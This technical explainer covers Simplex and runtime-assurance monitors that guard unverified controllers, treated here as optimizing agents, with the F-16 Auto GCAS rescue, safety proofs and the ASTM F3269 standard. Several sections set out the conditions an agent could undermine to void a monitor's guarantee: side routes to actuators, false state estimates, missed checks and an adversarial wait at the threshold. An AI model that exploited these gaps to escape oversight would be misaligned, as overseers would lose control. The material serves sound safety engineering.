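# Simplex and runtime-assurance architectures when the monitored controller is an optimizing agent

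## How a simple controller guards a complex one

Runtime assurance (RTA) keeps a machine safe while it operates by monitoring it and overriding an unverified component whenever that component's commands would lead to danger. The unverified component can be a human operator, complex control software or a neural network. Engineers have applied RTA to aircraft, road vehicles, walking robots and spacecraft, usually because they wanted a capable controller but had no practical way to prove it safe. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, is the form of RTA in which a monitor switches control from a complex controller to a simple, verified one. Its designers mainly had faulty software in mind, but some of the controllers that engineers now want to monitor this way are different because they choose actions according to how well those actions serve an objective.

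### The F-16 recovery of May 2016

On 5 May 2016 two F-16s from an Arizona Air National Guard squadron were practising air combat, one flown by an instructor and the other by a student from an allied nation. The student rolled, pulled into a turn of more than 8 g (eight times the force of gravity) and lost consciousness. He said he had none of the tunnel vision that usually gives a pilot some warning, according to Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor*. The aircraft went into a dive that began at 17,000 feet, with the nose 55 degrees down and the engine in full afterburner, according to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016). AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* adds that the aircraft was upside down.

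Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe the next few seconds in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The instructor radioed "two, recover" as the student passed 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000. A cockpit warning sounded "altitude, altitude". The instructor shouted a third time at about 9,000 feet, just as the aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over the controls.

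Auto GCAS continuously predicts the aircraft's trajectory and compares it with a terrain profile built from onboard elevation data. When the predicted trajectory touches the profile, an autopilot flies one fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft abruptly upright and then pulling about 5 g until it is clear of the ground. The roll comes first because pulling while inverted would steepen the dive. The student regained consciousness during the pull and added to it himself, as Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Once the flight path is safe, the system returns control to the pilot.

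The rescue was the fourth that the Air Force credited to Auto GCAS, which Lockheed Martin developed with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. Shapiro reports in *Point of Recovery* that the test programme, which ended in 2010, recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Lockheed Martin has since counted 13 pilots saved. The system protects pilots who are distracted, overloaded, disoriented or unconscious, and a pilot who is awake and disagrees with it can override it.

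### The control loop and the three parts of Simplex

Control engineers call the machine under control the plant. Its state is the set of quantities that, together with the commands it receives, determine how it will move next. For an aircraft, these include position, speed and attitude. Sensors measure the state, and a controller turns the measurements into commands. The student was the controller until he passed out. Actuators, such as the motors that move the tail surfaces, carry out the commands. This changes the plant's state, which the sensors measure again, and the cycle repeats as a feedback loop.

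A runtime-assurance mechanism sits between the controller and the actuators. Hobbs and colleagues describe it as a function that takes the current state and the controller's proposed command, and outputs the command that the actuators receive. The function has to keep the plant within its safety limits and, as far as that allows, leave the controller's command unchanged.

Auto GCAS has a different order of priorities, which is first to do no harm, then to avoid interfering with the pilot, and then to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low and in close formation on purpose, and they once resisted the technology, so the system waits until the last moment when its manoeuvre will still work. According to The Aviationist, Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle, so it may be unable to start a recovery that requires less power than the pilot has set.

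Simplex has three components. The complex controller runs the plant in normal operation and comes with no guarantee. The safety controller is simple enough for engineers to verify, but usually performs worse at the task. The safety monitor uses measurements to select which of the two controls the plant. The complex controller is also called the advanced, primary or high-performance controller, and the safety controller is also called the baseline or backup controller.

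Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, in *SOTER*, a programming framework for robots, spell out what happens in one control cycle, with a surveillance drone as their example:

1. The sensors report, and software combines their readings into a state estimate, the best available reckoning of where the drone is and how it is moving.
2. The complex controller computes its next command, for instance to fly fast towards the next waypoint.
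3. The monitor checks whether the drone could break a safety requirement, such as staying clear of buildings, before the monitor's next check.
4. If it could not, the complex controller stays in charge. If it could, the monitor switches to the safety controller, which steers the drone back towards safer ground.
5. Once the drone is well inside the safe region, the monitor hands control back.

The region in which the complex controller can regain control is smaller than the region in which the drone must stay. Without that gap, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, and Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* that careless switching can itself make the controlled system unstable.

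The monitor must switch to the safety controller while the plant is still in the safe set, the states from which some available control can keep it within its limits forever. A car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside the safe set because braking cannot stop it in time.

### Origins in software upgrades

Simplex began as an attempt to let factories and defence systems change their software without shutting down. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a process change which improved yield and quality, and demonstrated it on a pilot plant. The factory never adopted the change because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had stopped production.

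The standard protection at the time was to run identical copies of a program on several computers and act on the majority's output. But the copies share any design errors, and voting makes upgrades difficult. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the computers, the others outvote the new version even when it is better, but upgrading the majority means that a bug in the new version makes the system fail. Simplex dropped the requirement that controllers agree. Two controllers may issue quite different commands as long as both keep the plant within the same safety requirements, much as an oxygen mask and a pressurized cabin both keep a passenger alive.

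The group built a demonstration around an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could rewrite the controller while it ran and put in any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that control could improve but never degrade. A second version spread the work over three computers, and they claimed it was protected even against an intruder with full administrative privileges on one of them. This early work therefore considered malice, but only on a single machine that two uncompromised ones could outvote. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the approach to a vapour-deposition process from semiconductor manufacturing, still with the purpose of introducing upgrades while the system ran.

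Lui Sha gave the idea its general form in a 2001 article in *IEEE Software*. Foo, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides that shares the article's title, lays out the argument. Complexity breeds bugs, additional effort removes them at a diminishing rate, and every budget is finite. A simple model consistent with all this gives the probability that a program runs without failure for a time *t* as

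R(t) = e^(−kCt/E),

where *C* is the program's complexity, *E* the effort spent on developing it and *k* a constant. Set *k*, *C* and *t* to 1 and spend ten units of effort on one program, and its reliability is about 0.90. Split the same effort among three independently written programs that vote, and each has a reliability of about 0.74, while the majority is right about 83 percent of the time. Diversity alone has made things worse. But a component with a tenth of the complexity reaches 0.90 for a tenth of the effort, which is the case for spending the most rigorous work on a small core that looks after the critical requirements.

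*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program they have verified and a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any item. A single pass then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails, or a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct whatever the fast program contains.

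Control differs from sorting in that a monitor often cannot tell whether a steering command is correct. It can still work out whether the safety controller could recover from the state the command would produce. Sha's rule is to reject the command if the safety controller could not recover, and otherwise to accept it even though it may be incorrect. His example from practice is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight-control software is backed by a secondary controller based on control laws from the older 747. Under the new software, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the old control laws can stabilize.

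### Why engineers leave the complex part unverified

Verifying a program means showing that it meets its requirements in every case, and the number of cases grows with the program's complexity. In commercial aviation, developers must show that safety holds under any failure more likely than about one in a billion flight hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight, so testing alone cannot show this. Even conventional software can be too complex to verify to the required level. Sha describes a flight guidance system that cannot be certified beyond Level C of the avionics software standard for this reason, yet it steers an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest level. The flight-control system as a whole must meet Level A.

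Neural networks make this harder because their behaviour depends on many numerical weights set by training rather than written by an engineer to a specification. Nesti and colleagues list three sources of failure: objects absent from the training data, tiny deliberate changes to an input that no human would notice, and unpredictable computing times. They treat the network as untrustworthy by definition and focus on the system around it.

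Simplex avoids the difficulty because the proof of safety does not involve the complex controller. Engineers can replace or retrain that controller without repeating the proof, and the proof gets no harder as the controller grows more capable. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, by Mehmood, Bak and colleagues, goes further and leaves the safety controller unverified too. In this design, the safety controller proposes a sequence of commands that would bring the plant to safety. The monitor checks the sequence before the complex controller may act, and keeps the last sequence that passed as a fallback. The safety proof then depends on the monitor, which needs an accurate model of the plant and must check sequences quickly.

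Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance is meant to increase confidence in a system's safety, not to replace all confidence in the complex controller.

### Controllers that optimize

An optimizing agent is a controller that selects actions, through training or planning, based on how well they serve an objective. A planning agent uses a model of the plant to predict where different sequences of commands would lead, then begins executing the sequence that scores best. Trained agents usually come from reinforcement learning.

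The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number from a formula that its designers wrote. For a patrol drone the formula might award 1 for each waypoint reached and subtract 0.01 for each tenth of a second that passes. The return is the total reward over a run, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …,

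where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning is trial and error with the return as the score. A training program runs the policy many times, often in simulation, and adjusts it so that actions which led to high returns become more likely. "Goal" here means only this pressure towards a higher return, and implies nothing about what, if anything, the agent experiences.

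The drone's formula contains no term for near misses, so a fast path past the corner of a building scores higher than a wide, slow one. Training will favour the fast path as long as crashes are rare enough. Desai and colleagues saw similar behaviour in tests of an off-the-shelf drone controller optimized for time, which overshot at speed and followed trajectories that collided with obstacles. A second controller, built from data, mostly followed a figure-of-eight course but sometimes strayed dangerously far from it. Both were usable for most of a mission, which is the situation Simplex suits.

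Such controllers are attractive because they perform well on tasks for which good control laws are hard to write by hand. Mehmood and colleagues note that designers increasingly consider replacing traditional high-level control methods with deep reinforcement learning, in which the policy is a neural network, although classical verification methods are poorly suited to it. A monitor also makes it less dangerous to train an agent on the physical machine, where trial and error would otherwise cause crashes. During such training, the agent also learns from the overrides.

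Advocates of the architecture make broad claims for it. Sha calls his sorting system provably correct for all possible sorting components, including a human sorter, and Hobbs and colleagues write that the guarantee holds "regardless of the chosen primary controller". This breadth is reasonable because a monitor that checks only where the plant is heading does not depend on why the controller is taking it there. But the guarantee does depend on other conditions. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the verified parts and that those parts run on time, while Desai and colleagues assume that the state estimates are accurate to within known bounds. A programming error violates such conditions only by accident, but training can find and reinforce behavior that weakens them if it also raises an optimizing agent's return, even if nobody intended this. An override that interrupts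 the task also reduces the agent's reward. It is therefore an open question whether a guarantee for any complex controller extends to one with a goal.

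## The safety guarantee and the conditions it depends on

The Simplex guarantee rests on a short proof, and a worked example shows what the proof assumes. A car is heading straight for a wall, and unverified software controls its brakes and motor. The brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s², the motor can speed it up by at most 3 m/s², and a monitor checks the car every 0.1 seconds.

### Which states are safe

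Two numbers describe the car's state: its speed *v* and its distance *d* to a line just short of the wall. The safety requirement is that the car must not cross the line, so *d* must never fall below zero. Hobbs and colleagues write every such requirement as a function φᵢ of the state *x*, and the constraint set contains the states that meet all of them at that moment:

C = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}.

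Some states in C are already hopeless. Braking from speed *v* takes a distance of v²/2b, where *b* is the braking deceleration, so a car at 20 m/s needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. With 30 m left it has broken no limit yet, but even under full braking it will cross the line at 10 m/s. The safe set leaves such states out:

S = {(d, v) : d ≥ v²/2b}.

A car in S can stay in S by braking fully. Its distance to the line then shrinks at the rate *v*, and so does the distance it needs to stop. The spare distance, d − v²/2b, therefore stays constant until the car is at rest. Control theorists call a set forward invariant if no trajectory that starts in it leaves. Forward invariance depends on both the plant and its controller, so S is forward invariant under full braking but not under full acceleration. A set is control invariant if at least one controller, working within the actuators' limits, makes it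 forward invariant. The largest control invariant set inside C is the viability kernel. This is the safe set in the strict sense, because no controller can keep the system in C if it starts outside the kernel.

School physics is enough to compute the kernel for the car. For more complicated machines, engineers often use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies to driver assistance in motor racing. This method assigns each state x a value V(x), the smallest safety margin that would occur from then on under the best possible control. The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero. For the car, V is the spare distance, which is 5 m when the car is doing 20 m/s with 45 m left. Hobbs and colleagues warn that methods for computing such sets do not generally scale to complex systems with many state variables, and may find only a small part of the true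 safe set.

### The switching rule and its proof

A particular safety controller may be unable to protect the whole safe set. If the car's safety controller braked at a comfortable 2.5 m/s², it would need 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a recoverable set R inside C. If the system starts in R, the safety controller keeps it there. In the running example the safety controller brakes at the full 5 m/s², so R and the safe set are the same.

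Let F(x, u) be the state one cycle after *x* if the actuators carry out command *u*. Let u_c be the complex controller's command and u_s(x) the safety controller's. The Simplex rule sends the actuators

u = u_c, if F(x, u_c) is in R;
u = u_s(x), otherwise.

The proof is by induction on the number of cycles. Suppose the system starts in R and is still in R after *i* cycles. If the monitor accepts the complex controller's command, the next state is in R, because that is what the monitor tested. If the monitor rejects the command, the next state is in R because the safety controller never takes the system out of R. So the system is also in R after *i* + 1 cycles, and therefore after any number of cycles. Since R lies inside C, the system is within its limits at every check.

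The argument does not depend on how the complex controller arrived at u_c. It also allows the monitor to reject harmless commands, since the safety controller's command always preserves R. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) use this freedom in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, where a delivery robot's safety controller stays in charge for a minimum "dwell time" after a handover to prevent rapid alternation between controllers.

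This rule requires the monitor to predict the effect of a specific command. A simpler monitor looks only at the state and allows for the worst command the actuators could carry out before the next check. For the car that is 0.1 seconds of full acceleration. Starting at 20 m/s, the car covers 2.0 m and reaches 20.3 m/s, from which it needs another 41.2 m to stop. The trigger threshold is therefore 43.2 m, not 40 m. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, give the general formula. The complex controller may stay in charge only while

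d > v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv),

where *A* is the greatest acceleration and ε the longest time between checks. They used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof, to show that a robot obeying this rule never hits a stationary obstacle. The result holds for all values of *A*, *b* and ε, and on curved paths as well as straight ones.

The thresholds for the example car show how much slower checking costs:

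| Speed | Braking distance | Threshold, checks every 0.1 s | Threshold, checks every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10.0 m | 11.6 m | 18.6 m |
| 20 m/s | 40.0 m | 43.2 m | 56.6 m |
| 30 m/s | 90.0 m | 94.8 m | 114.6 m |

A monitor that examines each command can be more lenient. If the car had 42.5 m left at 20 m/s, this monitor would let it coast, because it would still have 40.5 m left and needs 40 m to stop, but would refuse full acceleration. The monitor that looks only at the state would already have handed over control.

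Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, turned this reasoning into a general proof rule at NASA. Whoever uses it has to prove three things about a system:

- It starts safe, in a state where either the monitor's condition or a separate handover condition holds.
- While the complex controller runs, with checks at least every τ seconds, the system stays safe, and whenever the monitor's condition fails the handover condition holds.
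- From any state that meets the handover condition, the safety controller keeps the system safe for as long as it runs.

In their own braking example, the complex controller is a black box, and they assume only that it has a maximum acceleration. They report discovering the necessary limit on the time between checks only by attempting the proof.

The same method works when the obstacle is another car. *Slow Down, Move Over* (Strauss and Mitsch, 2023) verifies rules for two cars travelling in one lane. While the gap between them is large enough, each car may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. When the gap is too small, the rear car must brake at a set minimum rate. The required gap allows for a reaction time, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to these rules, describes the rear car's behaviour during that time as "arbitrary".

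A monitor cannot guarantee safety by simulating the complex controller for a second or two and switching only if the simulation breaks a limit. A car coasting at 20 m/s with 25 m left will still be 5 m clear after one second, so it passes a one-second test even though it needs 40 m to stop. A two-second look-ahead would be too short for any coasting car faster than 20 m/s. Miller and colleagues show the same problem in a plant with only three states, and note that a longer look-ahead does not fix it because the path to disaster can be longer too. In their simulations of vehicles following a leader, monitors of this popular type sometimes let the follower break its separation limit.

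### Storing the set as a formula or simulating it

The monitor needs a way to check whether a state is in R. An explicit monitor uses a formula for R, such as the inequality for the car, or a stored map of R. An implicit monitor simulates the safety controller from the predicted next state and checks that the controller would succeed.

The simulation can be finite even though the guarantee has no time limit. Engineers pick a small backup set B in which the system can stay safely forever, such as all states where the car is at rest before the line. A state is in R if the safety controller would bring the system to B within *N* cycles without leaving C. At 20.3 m/s the car takes just over four seconds to stop, so 41 cycles are enough. For machines that cannot stop, Hobbs and colleagues give loiter circles for aeroplanes and safe orbits for spacecraft as backup sets. Auto GCAS is an implicit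 monitor because it predicts trajectories.

An explicit set takes little computation to check during operation, but someone has to compute it beforehand, and it may be smaller than necessary. Simulation works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but its forecasts become less accurate the further ahead they go, and a simulation that samples the path at intervals can miss a violation between two samples. Hobbs and colleagues ran both kinds of Simplex monitor on a model much like the car, and the behaviour was nearly identical.

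A small R is safe, but it makes the monitor take control from the complex controller needlessly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) enlarges R by keeping several safety controllers in reserve and assembling a region at run time to suit the robot's current situation.

### Filters that make the smallest correction

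Simplex replaces the whole command, while other safety filters change it only as much as safety requires. These filters usually use a control barrier function h(x), which is zero on the boundary of a control invariant set and positive inside it. For the car, h can be the spare distance, d − v²/(2b).

The filter limits how fast *h* may fall. Forbidding any fall would be far too strict, because only full braking keeps the spare distance constant, and the car would have to brake however far away the wall was. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes the same difficulty with controllers taken straight from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Barrier functions avoid it by letting *h* fall quickly when it is large and not at all when it reaches zero:

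dh/dt ≥ −κh,

where κ is a positive number the designer chooses. For a commanded acceleration *a*, the spare distance changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b), so the condition becomes

a ≤ b(κh/v − 1).

Take κ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s. The filter leaves the command alone until the car is 72 m from the line. At 60 m it permits coasting but no acceleration, at 50 m it insists on braking at 2.5 m/s² or more, and at 40 m it demands the full 5 m/s². With κ = 10 it does nothing until 43.2 m, about where the Simplex monitor would switch. (The condition assumes continuous correction, so a filter that holds each command for 0.1 seconds needs a little extra margin.)

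When there are several commands at once, such as steering and braking, the filter solves a small optimization problem in every cycle to find the permitted command closest to the complex controller's. Hobbs and colleagues call this active set invariance filtering. With an explicit set it requires no safety controller, though they recommend keeping one in case the optimization finds no solution. The filter in *On Safety and Liveness Filtering Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2023) is closer to Simplex, because it selects the nearest safe command only when the state reaches the boundary. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) builds the barrier function directly from an existing invariant set.

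Hobbs and colleagues attribute chatter, meaning rapid back-and-forth changes in the command, to Simplex switching and say that filters eliminate it, but Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer list it as a drawback of filters. Chatter does not affect the safety guarantee, because both methods keep the system in an invariant set for any command the complex controller sends.

### Black-Box Simplex

In ordinary Simplex somebody has to prove that the safety controller never leads out of R. This can be as hard as the problem Simplex was supposed to avoid. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, set out in detail how the design with an unverified safety controller avoids this. Each cycle runs as follows:

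1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The safety controller, which may itself be an unverified neural network, extends this command into a plan that should bring the system to safety.
3. The monitor checks whether the plan is permanently safe. The system must stay within its limits throughout the plan, and forever after if the last command repeats, under every disturbance the model allows.
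4. If the plan passes, it replaces the stored plan. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the old plan stays.
5. The actuators carry out the first command of the stored plan, and the monitor deletes that command.

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 45 m from the line, and the complex controller commands full acceleration. The safety controller proposes one cycle of acceleration followed by full braking. This plan would stop the car 1.8 m before the line, so the monitor accepts it and the car accelerates. One cycle later, the complex controller commands full acceleration again. The car is now 43.0 m from the line, but accelerating for another cycle and then stopping would take 44.5 m. The monitor rejects the new plan, so the car follows the rest of the old one, which is all braking, and stops 1.8 m before the line as predicted.

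This proof is also by induction, but it shows that the stored plan stays safe. After the first command of a permanently safe plan is executed, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. The system is therefore safe whatever the two controllers output, provided that it starts with a safe plan and the monitor is correct. Mehmood and colleagues note that this guarantee alone is weak, because a monitor that rejected every new plan would also be correct. They prove separately that a good enough monitor and safety controller never interfere with a complex controller whose commands are all recoverable. In one simulation, 15 F-16s with neural networks as both controllers crossed a circle at the same time. Two aircraft collided when the networks flew unsupervised, while under Black-Box Simplex all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

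Miller and colleagues count Black-Box Simplex as safe only if the safe states form a recoverable set for the safety controller. Mehmood and colleagues instead require the monitor to accept only plans that are safe forever. This is easy to check when a plan ends with a parked car, but for a machine that has to keep moving, the designers still need a geometric argument or an invariant set.

### Why the proof covers malicious commands

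Both inductions hold for all possible outputs of the complex controller. For ordinary Simplex, the theorem is that the state is in R after every cycle, for every sequence of commands u_c and every disturbance within the stated bounds. The theorem involves no probabilities, so the guarantee holds however often the controller issues even the worst command. This matters for an optimizing agent because testing estimates how often a controller issues dangerous commands in conditions like those of the test, and further training, or a planner that searches for unusual solutions, can make a rare command common.

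A complex controller whose objective was to hit the wall could wait until the car was 43.3 m away at 20 m/s, just outside the threshold, and then accelerate as hard as possible. The monitor would hand over control at the next check, and the car would stop 8 cm before the line. The controller can do no worse, because the threshold already allows for its most harmful action. The guarantee also has some experimental support. Barrier-based Simplex, a related design that derives its switching rule from a barrier function, kept a simulated local power grid safe during adversarial attacks on its neural-network controller, according to an abstract in the National Science Foundation's public repository.

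But these proofs count only commands that arrive at the monitor as outputs. Software can also write to shared memory, take up processor time or send messages over a network, and the theorem doesn't cover any of these actions. Even an ordinary command has consequences beyond the next state in the model. For example, a controller can steer the car onto ice using only permissible commands, and the brakes will then work less well.

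### The six conditions

The proof uses six conditions, and the car shows what happens when each one fails.

1. The plant model and its error bounds hold. The monitor predicts the next state with F, and the braking figure of 5 m/s² is part of F. If a wet road reduces it to 4 m/s², a car that begins to brake at 20 m/s with 43.2 m left crosses the line at about 7 m/s. Designers can assume 4 m/s² from the start, at the price of a threshold of 53.5 m. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that a formal proof cannot show whether its model is realistic. Strauss and Mitsch accordingly derive run-time checks from their proof, which compare the measured motion with the model and reveal when the proof has stopped applying.

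2. The constraints describe the harm. The proof keeps the system in C and does nothing else. The car's constraint concerns one line on the road, so the guarantee would survive a collision with a cyclist on the way there. Even careful definitions leave gaps. One requirement that Mitsch and colleagues study is that the robot must be at rest in any collision with a moving obstacle. A robot can satisfy this by stopping directly in front of something that has no room to brake, so they also prove a stricter version that leaves others enough space.

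3. The state estimate is accurate within its stated bound. The monitor never sees the true state. Miller and colleagues describe the standard remedy, which is to test every state consistent with the sensor readings. If the car's distance reading can be wrong by 1 m and its speed reading by 0.5 m/s, the threshold at an indicated 20 m/s rises from 43.2 m to 46.3 m. An error larger than the stated bound voids the guarantee, whatever caused it.

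4. The assurance components run correctly and on time. A single missed check at the threshold gives the complex controller a second tenth of a second, and the car ends up 3.3 m too close to stop. Mitsch and colleagues write that without a time limit their robot would be unsafe "because its control might never run". The monitor's code must also implement the rule, and the safety controller must behave as the proof requires. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running the unverified controllers on separate hardware so that they cannot crash the operating system the monitor depends on.

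5. The assurance components control every route to the plant. F(x, u) has only one command in it, the one that passed through the switch. Suppose the complex controller has a second connection to the motor and can keep pushing at 3 m/s² while the safety controller brakes at 5 m/s². The car then slows by only 2 m/s² and needs 100 m to stop. The safety controller needs enough reach of its own as well, which Auto GCAS lacks where the throttle is concerned.

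6. None of this changes. The induction uses the same F, C, R and safety controller in every cycle. Worn brakes, a revised map or an update to the monitor's software produce a different system, which needs its own proof. Only the complex controller may change freely, because it enters the proof as an arbitrary command. It can even go on learning while it drives, as long as the changes stay inside it.

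## The ASTM standard for run-time assurance of aircraft

A manufacturer that wants to put an unverified controller on an aircraft has to convince a regulator that conditions like these hold. Since 2017, ASTM International, whose committees write technical standards for industry, has provided a common framework for making that case, called F3269. The current edition is F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021).

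### Certifying the guard instead of the component

Regulators normally rely on design-time assurance. Developers follow standards such as DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware, and produce evidence that they built each component with enough rigour for the harm its failure could cause. Machine-learning software fits this process badly, and so do some ordinary parts. For example, a component from the car industry may have a long service record, but its buyer may have no source code or design documents to show an aviation authority. F3269 allows such a component to stay uncertified if certified parts around it bound its behaviour.

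ASTM calls the guarded component the "complex function" and the component that takes over from it the "recovery function". In a Simplex system, these are the complex controller and the safety controller. ASTM's terms are broader because the guarded component need not be a controller. It could be an algorithm that combines sensor readings, according to *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues from the working group that revised the standard. The "larger system" is whatever the applicant has to keep safe, which may be the whole aircraft or only its engine.

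ASTM published the first edition, F3269-17, in 2017 as *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*. The 2021 revision, F3269-21, extended the scope beyond flight behaviour, added rules on coverage and on multiple monitors, and stated that a human may serve as the complex function or the recovery function. No newer edition seems to exist. ASTM listed F3269-21 as active in March 2026, and GlobalSpec's document history showed only the 2017 and 2021 editions in June 2026.

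### From sensor data to recovery

The architecture consists of the complex function and four kinds of assured component: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. A component is assured if there is enough evidence to show an acceptable level of rigour. Anything without that evidence is unassured, and the assured components may not use unassured data directly.

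Data therefore enters through the input manager, which turns unassured data into assured data in two ways. Data conditioning catches individual values that are impossible. A magnetometer might deliver a compass heading as a 32-bit integer, which can hold numbers in the billions, so the input manager marks anything outside 0 to 360 degrees as invalid. Dynamic consistency checking compares independent measurements using a known model of behaviour. If satellite positions show a drone moving 50 m in a second while its accelerometers show it hovering, at least one sensor is wrong. The input manager must also report the accuracy, precision, latency and update rate of everything it passes on. False but plausible data might still pass these checks and be treated as assured.

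The safety monitor can watch the complex function's commands, the commands leaving the switch, the behaviour of the larger system, or any combination of these. A monitor that reads the complex function's commands has to receive them through the input manager. In the draft that Nagarajan and colleagues describe, those unassured commands still went straight into the monitor, and the working group was debating whether to reroute them. A monitor may consist of several smaller ones that use different methods and inputs, in which case an arbitrator has to reduce their recommendations to a single choice.

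Only the monitor controls the switch, which must have exactly one source of output at all times. The switch receives the complex function's commands directly because it passes them on in normal operation.

A recovery function may use only assured data, and its output must be available when the function is selected. If there are several recovery functions, the monitor needs a priority scheme, such as choosing the one with the least risky outcome. Recovery can be drastic. In ALAADy, a German Aerospace Center study of cargo delivery by low-flying unmanned aircraft, the monitor enforces a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted area. If the aircraft crosses it, the recovery function terminates the flight so that the aircraft cannot reach a populated area.

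The monitor must also support handing control back to the complex function. ASTM allows this once the complex function's behaviour "has become acceptable", without requiring anyone to first find out why it was unacceptable.

### Bounds, trigger threshold and timing

The designer first sets predefined bounds, the limits within which the larger system is safe. They correspond roughly to the edge of the constraint set. If the system leaves them, the runtime assurance has failed, whatever the complex function did to cause it. The trigger threshold lies inside the bounds. ASTM calls the space within the threshold the nominal region and the space between the threshold and the bounds the recovery region, and sets out four possible courses of events:

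- The system stays in the nominal region and the complex function stays in charge.
- The system crosses the threshold, a recovery function brings it back, and the complex function resumes.
- The system crosses the threshold and stays in the recovery region, safe but under the recovery function's control.
- The recovery function cannot hold the system, which leaves the bounds.

ASTM does not require a Simplex-style proof that the last of these can never happen. The designer must define a threshold at which recovery will keep the system within its bounds, and may justify that threshold with any engineering practice acceptable for verifying the design.

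The threshold must leave enough time for the recovery to work, and ASTM gave a detailed breakdown of this time in the 2017 edition. Suppose a delivery drone is flying at its top speed of 20 m/s towards the edge of a geofence it must stay inside. The sensors and input manager need 0.2 seconds to deliver a reading (the input delay), the monitor and switch need 0.1 seconds (the decision delay), and the recovery function needs 0.2 seconds to begin the manoeuvre. These add up to a response time of 0.5 seconds, during which the drone covers 10 m. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 5 seconds and 50 m to stop. The full recovery time is 5.5 seconds, so the threshold must be at least 60 m inside the fence, plus any safety buffer. If the recovery is a remote pilot taking over, the response time also includes the pilot's reaction time, and a three-second reaction would add 60 m.

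The 2021 edition replaced these definitions with a general requirement to quantify and address every delay from sensor input to the end of the recovery, and moved the example of how to do it to an appendix.

The 2017 edition also suggested that repeated recoveries within one mission may indicate that the complex function is not performing properly. This advice matters when the controller is an optimizer, but the main text of the 2021 edition has no equivalent. It recommends an acceptable false alarm rate and tells designers to prevent frequent switching, so a designer could respond to constant recoveries by adjusting the threshold without examining the controller.

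### Coverage

A monitor is useless where no recovery works, and a recovery function is useless where no monitor can tell that it is needed. ASTM therefore has designers work out the coverage of the whole arrangement. They start from the operating points at which they expect the larger system to operate, described by whatever quantities matter, such as speed, height or sensor range. For each recovery function they determine the set of points D_RF at which they can assure, at design time, that it keeps the system safe. For each monitor they determine the set D_M at which they can assure that it detects misbehaviour. The coverage is then

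D_RTA = (D_RF1 ∪ D_RF2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M1 ∪ D_M2 ∪ …),

that is, all the points at which at least one recovery function and at least one monitor work.

Suppose the delivery drone from earlier has one monitor, which depends on satellite positioning, and two recovery functions. One lands the drone straight down, which requires solid, open ground. The other flies it home, but the designers have verified this only from a height of 40 m, which is above the trees.

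| Operating point | Working monitor | Working recovery | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over fields at 60 m | Yes | Land or fly home | Allowed |
| Over fields at 20 m | Yes | Land | Allowed |
| Over a lake at 60 m | Yes | Fly home | Allowed |
| Over a lake at 20 m | Yes | None | Disallowed |
| In a gorge with open ground but no satellite signal, at 20 m | No | Land | Disallowed |

The standard does not address anything outside the coverage. The designers can close a gap in the coverage or prohibit operation there. Verifying the flight home from 20 m would allow flights on the low route over the lake, and adding a second monitor with a different position sensor would allow flights in the gorge.

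Under a literal reading of the formula, a point would count as covered even if its only monitor detected excess speed and its only recovery function corrected height. Nagarajan and colleagues avoid this by requiring a monitor that can trigger a *suitable* recovery function, and the published monitor requirements also use the word "suitable".

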